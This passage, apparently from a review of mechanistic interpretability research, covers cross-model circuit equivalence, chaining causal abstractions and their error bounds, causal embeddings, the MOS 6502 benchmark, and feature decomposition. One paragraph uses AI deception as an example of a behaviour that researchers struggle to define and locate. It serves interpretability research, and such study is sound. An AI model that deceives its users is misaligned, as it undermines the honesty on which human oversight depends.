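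The circuit and the algorithm also differ in how well they apply to other models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reviews two earlier studies of this task. One found the same circuit in GPT-2 small and medium. The other found a different circuit in the Pythia models. That circuit was consistent across model sizes, although larger models needed more components. A list of attention heads from a small Pythia model is therefore incomplete for a large one, but the description of what the heads do may still be right.

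Many behaviours lack such a clear top level. He and colleagues use deception as an example. At the computational level, researchers have to define what counts as lying for an AI system and what the behaviour achieves. At the algorithmic level, they ask how a model represents the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. At the implementational level, they ask whether these representations are located in particular parts of the network. He and colleagues found that most research had concentrated on the implementational level, but without a definition of deception, researchers cannot tell whether a circuit for it is complete.

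### When do two models share an explanation?

Sun and Toneva look for a way to tell whether two models share an explanation that nobody has written down. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all of those networks, so they generate a sample by altering parts of a model outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged.

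They then compare internal states. Two networks count as similar if a linear map can turn the states of either into those of the other with little error. If models 1 and 2 have different explanations, a variant of model 1 should resemble another variant of model 1 more than it resembles model 2. If they share an explanation, either could be closer. Each of $n$ rounds makes this comparison once from each model's side. If $s$ is the number of comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer, the score is

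$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

There are 200 comparisons in 100 rounds. The score is 0 if the model's own variant is closer in all 200, and 1 if it is closer in 100.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known methods. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so behaviour hardly distinguished them. But the average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

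For indirect-object identification, the average scores within the two model families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, researchers could interpret Pythia-2.8b by studying Pythia-160M, which is about 18 times smaller. That would be very useful if it held for the largest models, but the biggest model they tested has under 3 billion weights.

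The method needs more prior knowledge than its definition suggests, because researchers must know the circuit before they can alter what lies outside it. Two pairs of models from different families also scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva are unsure why.

They also prove bounds that connect internal states to explanations. Let $d$ be the difference between two models' internal states and $K$ the most that a small change in a circuit can be magnified in those states. Then

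$$\text{difference between explanations} \ge \frac{d - \text{slack}}{K+1}$$

With $d = 0.5$, a slack of 0.1 and $K = 1$, the explanations differ by at least 0.2. With a slack of 0.5, the bound gives no information. The slack is small only if the models give similar outputs and, at each layer, the state and the output are each close to a linear function of the other. This condition is hard to meet in early layers. For example, in the GPT-2 model that added three numbers, the early layers kept the numbers separate and the total appeared only later.

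A second bound limits how different two explanations can be when the internal states are similar. The bound is weaker when an explanation's implementations can differ more from one another. Similar states are therefore poor evidence that two very general explanations are equivalent.

### Exact links form a chain

Equivalence relates different models to each other. To join several levels of one model, we need a result by Rubenstein and colleagues, who prove that exact transformations compose. Let $L$ be a model of the neurons, $M$ a model of the circuit and $H$ the algorithm. Suppose that $\tau_1$ and $\omega_1$ translate states and interventions from $L$ to $M$, and $\tau_2$ and $\omega_2$ translate them from $M$ to $H$. Then for every permitted intervention $i$ on the neurons,

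$$\tau_2\Big(\tau_1\big(P_L^{\,do(i)}\big)\Big) = \tau_2\Big(P_M^{\,do(\omega_1(i))}\Big) = P_H^{\,do(\omega_2(\omega_1(i)))}$$

The first equality holds because the lower link is exact, and the second because the upper link is. The combined map of interventions also reaches every permitted high-level intervention and preserves the order of interventions, since both of its parts do. So the chain from neurons to circuit to algorithm is an exact transformation.

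Suppose three wires in a circuit carry 4.9, 0.1 and 5.2 volts. These voltages translate to the bits 1, 0 and 1, which translate to the number 5. Setting the wires to 4.8, 5.1 and 0.2 volts translates to setting the bits to 1, 1 and 0, and then to setting the number to 6. If the volts-to-bits and bits-to-numbers translations are both exact for interventions on all three wires, we don't need to test the volts-to-numbers translation separately.

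Both links must use the same middle model, including its list of permitted interventions. This requirement is easy to overlook when the links come from different papers. If one team links a network to a circuit of 20 heads, and another links an algorithm to a circuit of 26 heads, the theorem does not connect the algorithm to the network.

### Approximate links can fail together

Links between descriptions of trained networks are rarely exact. For a given intervention, let $e_1$ be the error of the circuit model about the network, and $e_2$ the error of the algorithm about the circuit. The algorithm's error about the network is then at most

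$$e_{\text{total}} \le e_2 + K e_1$$

where $K$ is now the most by which $\tau_2$ can stretch a difference between two circuit states. This follows from the triangle inequality. The algorithm's prediction is within $e_2$ of the translated circuit prediction, which is within $Ke_1$ of what the network does.

When $K$ is large, a small error can become a serious one. Suppose the circuit model predicts an activation of 0.49, the network's activation is 0.51, and the algorithm labels anything above 0.5 "plural". The lower link is off by 0.02 and the upper link is exact, yet the algorithm gets the subject's number wrong. No finite $K$ is large enough near such a threshold.

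Méloux and colleagues show that errors at most add up. They avoid the stretching by measuring error with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any event. Translating the outcomes cannot increase this distance, so $K = 1$. For models without randomness, the average error is the share of tests on which they disagree. If a circuit matches the network on 90% of tests and an algorithm matches the circuit on 90%, the algorithm matches the network on at least 80%. With five such links, the guarantee falls to 50%, though the actual agreement may be higher because errors can coincide or cancel.

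The result also assumes that testers choose interventions with compatible frequencies at every level. Suppose the circuit has 100 possible states, of which 99 count as "no carry" and one as "carry", and the circuit model is wrong only about the "carry" state. Someone who tests all 100 states equally often finds an error of 1%. Someone who tests the algorithm by setting "carry" and "no carry" equally often finds an error of 50%, even if the link from circuit to algorithm is perfect. When testers choose uniformly at each level, one way to avoid this mismatch is to have the same number of low-level states for every high-level value.

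The bound on the total error also depends on how error is measured. KL divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions, doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the total can't be bounded by simply adding the errors of the links. Méloux and colleagues bound it with an extra term that grows with the square root of the upper link's error. An upper error of 0.01 could therefore add on the order of 0.1 to the bound. Even when every link in a long chain scores well, the algorithm still needs to be tested directly against the network.

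### Fitting partial accounts into a larger model

Chaining abstractions requires each model to describe all of the one below it, except for details that don't matter, but most studies of language models cover only one task or one part of the network. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) extends causal abstraction to such partial models. Every high-level variable in an ordinary abstraction has a counterpart in the detailed model, but a causal embedding requires counterparts for only some of them, so several detailed models can each describe part of a larger model in more detail.

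Their example is an ecosystem with humans, predators, deer and squirrels. One detailed model covers human hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. Another covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The second model's wolves and eagles add up to "predators", and its two deer species to "deer". An embedding must also preserve causal routes. If hunting affects deer in the detailed model, some route from hunting to deer must exist in the larger model, although it may pass through variables that the detailed model lacks.

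Schooltink and Zennaro prove that if every embedding gives the right results for interventions, the larger model consistently joins the detailed ones. The theorem requires every variable of each detailed model to have a counterpart, so applying it here would first require removing the berry bushes from the first model.

There may be more than one consistent way to join the models. To see why, suppose that hunters and wolves are each present half the time, independently of each other. One study measures the effect of hunting on deer and another the effect of wolves. These invented figures give the chance that the deer population falls:

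| Hunting | Wolves | Joint model A | Joint model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 50% | 60% |
| Yes | No | 50% | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 80% |

In both joint models, hunting raises the average chance from 30% to 70%, and so do wolves. Each study therefore fits both joint models, but neither study shows what happens when hunters and wolves are both present. Schooltink and Zennaro note that consistent embeddings need not determine a unique joint model. They conjecture that it would be enough for at least one embedding to constrain every causal link. Read literally, that condition is too weak, because this example meets it and still allows two joint models.

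Explanations of a neural network could leave the same gap. Suppose one team shows how a model tracks names, another shows how it tracks grammatical number, and both processes affect the next word. Each team can be right about its own interventions without knowing what happens when both processes change. To find out, they have to intervene on both together, which is much easier in a network than in a forest.

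Researchers can also pool data from partial models. In a simulation, Schooltink and Zennaro translated 2,000 samples from one ecosystem model and 4,000 from the other into the shared variables. The merged data gave a better estimate of how deer and squirrel numbers vary together, with an error (KL divergence) of 0.22, compared with 0.34 and 0.77 for the separate datasets.

### A processor with known levels

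Engineers understand the MOS 6502 processor at every level, so a joined explanation of it can be checked against an agreed answer, which isn't possible for a language model. The chip was used in the Apple I, and a close relative ran an early Atari games console. Its transistors form logic gates, the gates form one-bit adders, and the adders form part of the unit that carries out arithmetic instructions on registers, which are small stores that each hold a number from 0 to 255.

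Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a simulated microprocessor as if it were an animal, with three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 mattered for only one or two of the games.

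The chip's transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, that a particular game may or may not need. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors. When Jonas and Kording analyzed the wiring, they found several apparent types of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type. They also applied other standard methods, including analyses of single transistors' activity and recordings of the whole device. The methods found real structure in the data but not the hierarchy of gates, adders and registers.

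This is mainly a warning about research methods. Jonas and Kording had complete data and could make any intervention, but the games used too many of the processor's functions at once. They suggest that removing transistors might have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Narrow tasks such as indirect-object identification give researchers some of this control over what a language model is doing.

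The benchmark by Méloux and colleagues poses the easier problem of checking levels that engineers have already supplied. It compares simulations of the 6502 at the transistor, gate and instruction levels, one pair at a time. All three simulations report the same register and status values, and the maps leave these values essentially unchanged. The comparison can therefore confirm that the simulations give the same results for an instruction, but not that a particular group of transistors forms a particular gate, because it doesn't match individual transistors or gates.

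### Is there one right way to divide a network?

Engineers designed the 6502 in modules, so it has an obvious division into parts, but a trained network may not. Researchers often look for a network's features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. The size of the dictionary affects what they find. A smaller one might contain a single item for dogs, and a larger one separate items for puppies and guide dogs, an effect called feature splitting.

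Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that feature splitting seems like a failure only if one assumes that a network has one true decomposition. They find this assumption in talk of "ground truth" features and in the ambition of "carving neural networks at their joints". They point out that in biology a neuron's firing can be a simple step in one mechanism and also the product of another mechanism made of ion channels, and that neither description is more real. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect the best choice to depend on whether researchers want to control a model, explain how it generalises or detect deception.

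Others think that networks have functional units of their own, which researchers should try to recover. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, argue that these units need not match neurons or layers. They propose to find them by compression, choosing the decomposition with the shortest description:

$$\text{length of description} = \text{wiring} + \text{sum of the components}$$

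Suppose a model labels 10 kinds of animal in 10 colours. A description that treats the model as one component needs a table of 100 combinations. If the model handles animal and colour independently, two tables of 10 entries and a short account of how they connect are enough. Splitting the tables further would not shorten the description, so two components is the right number. If the model treated black cats as a special case, the two-table description would be wrong about them, and the researchers would have to add the exception or accept the error.

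The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Gauderis and colleagues let the user choose how much error to accept, and they recognise that how easy an explanation is to understand depends on the reader, so different choices could lead to different decompositions. Their argument is theoretical and relies on a conjecture that the regularities a capable model uses will mostly make sense to people. They leave practical tools to later work.

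Williams and colleagues don't think every decomposition is equally good. If two dictionaries imply different outputs for the same change to a layer, at least one is wrong, regardless of what they are used for. But if they make the same predictions, it is hard to see what further fact would make one of them the true one.

A decomposition can be accurate for each component but inaccurate as a whole, so the complete model needs a separate test. For example, if ten components run in sequence, and each doubles the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the final error is $0.01 \times (2^{10} - 1) = 10.23$.

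### Treating the level as a hypothesis

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers treat the level at which a behaviour is organised as a hypothesis and test it with evidence from adjacent levels. This would make the choice of level partly an experimental question. Researchers tend to assume instead that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method examines.

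A team that finds a neuron that responds to plural subjects should check whether the rest of the layer still carries that information without it. In experiments on the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, researchers could still read task variables from the activity of the remaining population after excluding the individually selective neurons. Conversely, a team that finds a pattern across thousands of neurons should check whether a few of them are enough to produce the behaviour. In some image networks, changing single interpretable units altered the output.

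Hu and colleagues also suggest asking what stays the same across training runs and models, and using the answer to reconsider the level of description. For example, when researchers train several sparse autoencoders, the individual features may differ while the subspace they occupy stays much the same, which is a reason to build the explanation on the subspace. Similarly, in circuits for indirect-object identification, the algorithm can stay the same while its components change.

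Stability can't be the only criterion, though. Networks that succeed at the same task share the same behaviour, so a search for whatever is most stable could end with the behaviour researchers wanted to explain. Hu and colleagues guard against this by asking researchers to state precisely what they are explaining before they choose a level.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Two descriptions of a model can give different results without either being false, because researchers may have tested them on different inputs. For example, the benchmark tests the 6502 on single instructions that use only two simple ways of supplying data. If a game crashed on a chip that passed all these tests, the results would not conflict, because the game also uses untested instructions. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing both descriptions on the same inputs, with the same interventions.

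A wrong map can also make two correct descriptions disagree. The 6502's status register has eight bits, but one only reflects how the processor saved the register and another is unused. Méloux and colleagues ignore both bits, because otherwise every instruction that changes the status would seem to give different results across the simulations. In their gene network, a signal from cell 2 activates a gene in cells 1 and 3. If the map assigns the effect to cells 4 and 5 instead, this true rule looks false.

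Sometimes one description omits a component. If removing an attention head hardly changes the output, the head may be irrelevant, or other heads may have compensated for its loss. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that distinguishes between these two possibilities. Before a planned movement, a region in each half of the brain shows preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each side could restore the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing only one. In a network, researchers can likewise remove suspected backups together, or randomise the parts that an explanation treats as irrelevant.

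If none of this removes the conflict, one of the descriptions is probably false, but it can be hard to tell whether an explanation is false or the map is wrong. In the benchmark's example of a wrong intermediate step, the system doubles $x$ to get $m$, whereas the explanation triples $x$ and compensates in the next step. But if we match the explanation's $m$ to 1.5 times the system's $m$, the two agree under every intervention. Whether the explanation was false depends on whether we had an independent reason to match the two quantities one to one, for example because both are supposed to be a voltage.

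Other conflicts remain whichever map is used between the levels. Méloux and colleagues simulate a broken 6502 chip in which the highest bit of one register, worth 128, is stuck at 0. Loading 200 into the register leaves it at 72, and so does loading 72. According to the instruction-level description, the register holds different values in the two cases. But it is in the same state both times, so no way of reading it could make that description true of the broken chip. The pattern of errors also shows where the fault is, because values below 128 are correct and all others are exactly 128 too low.
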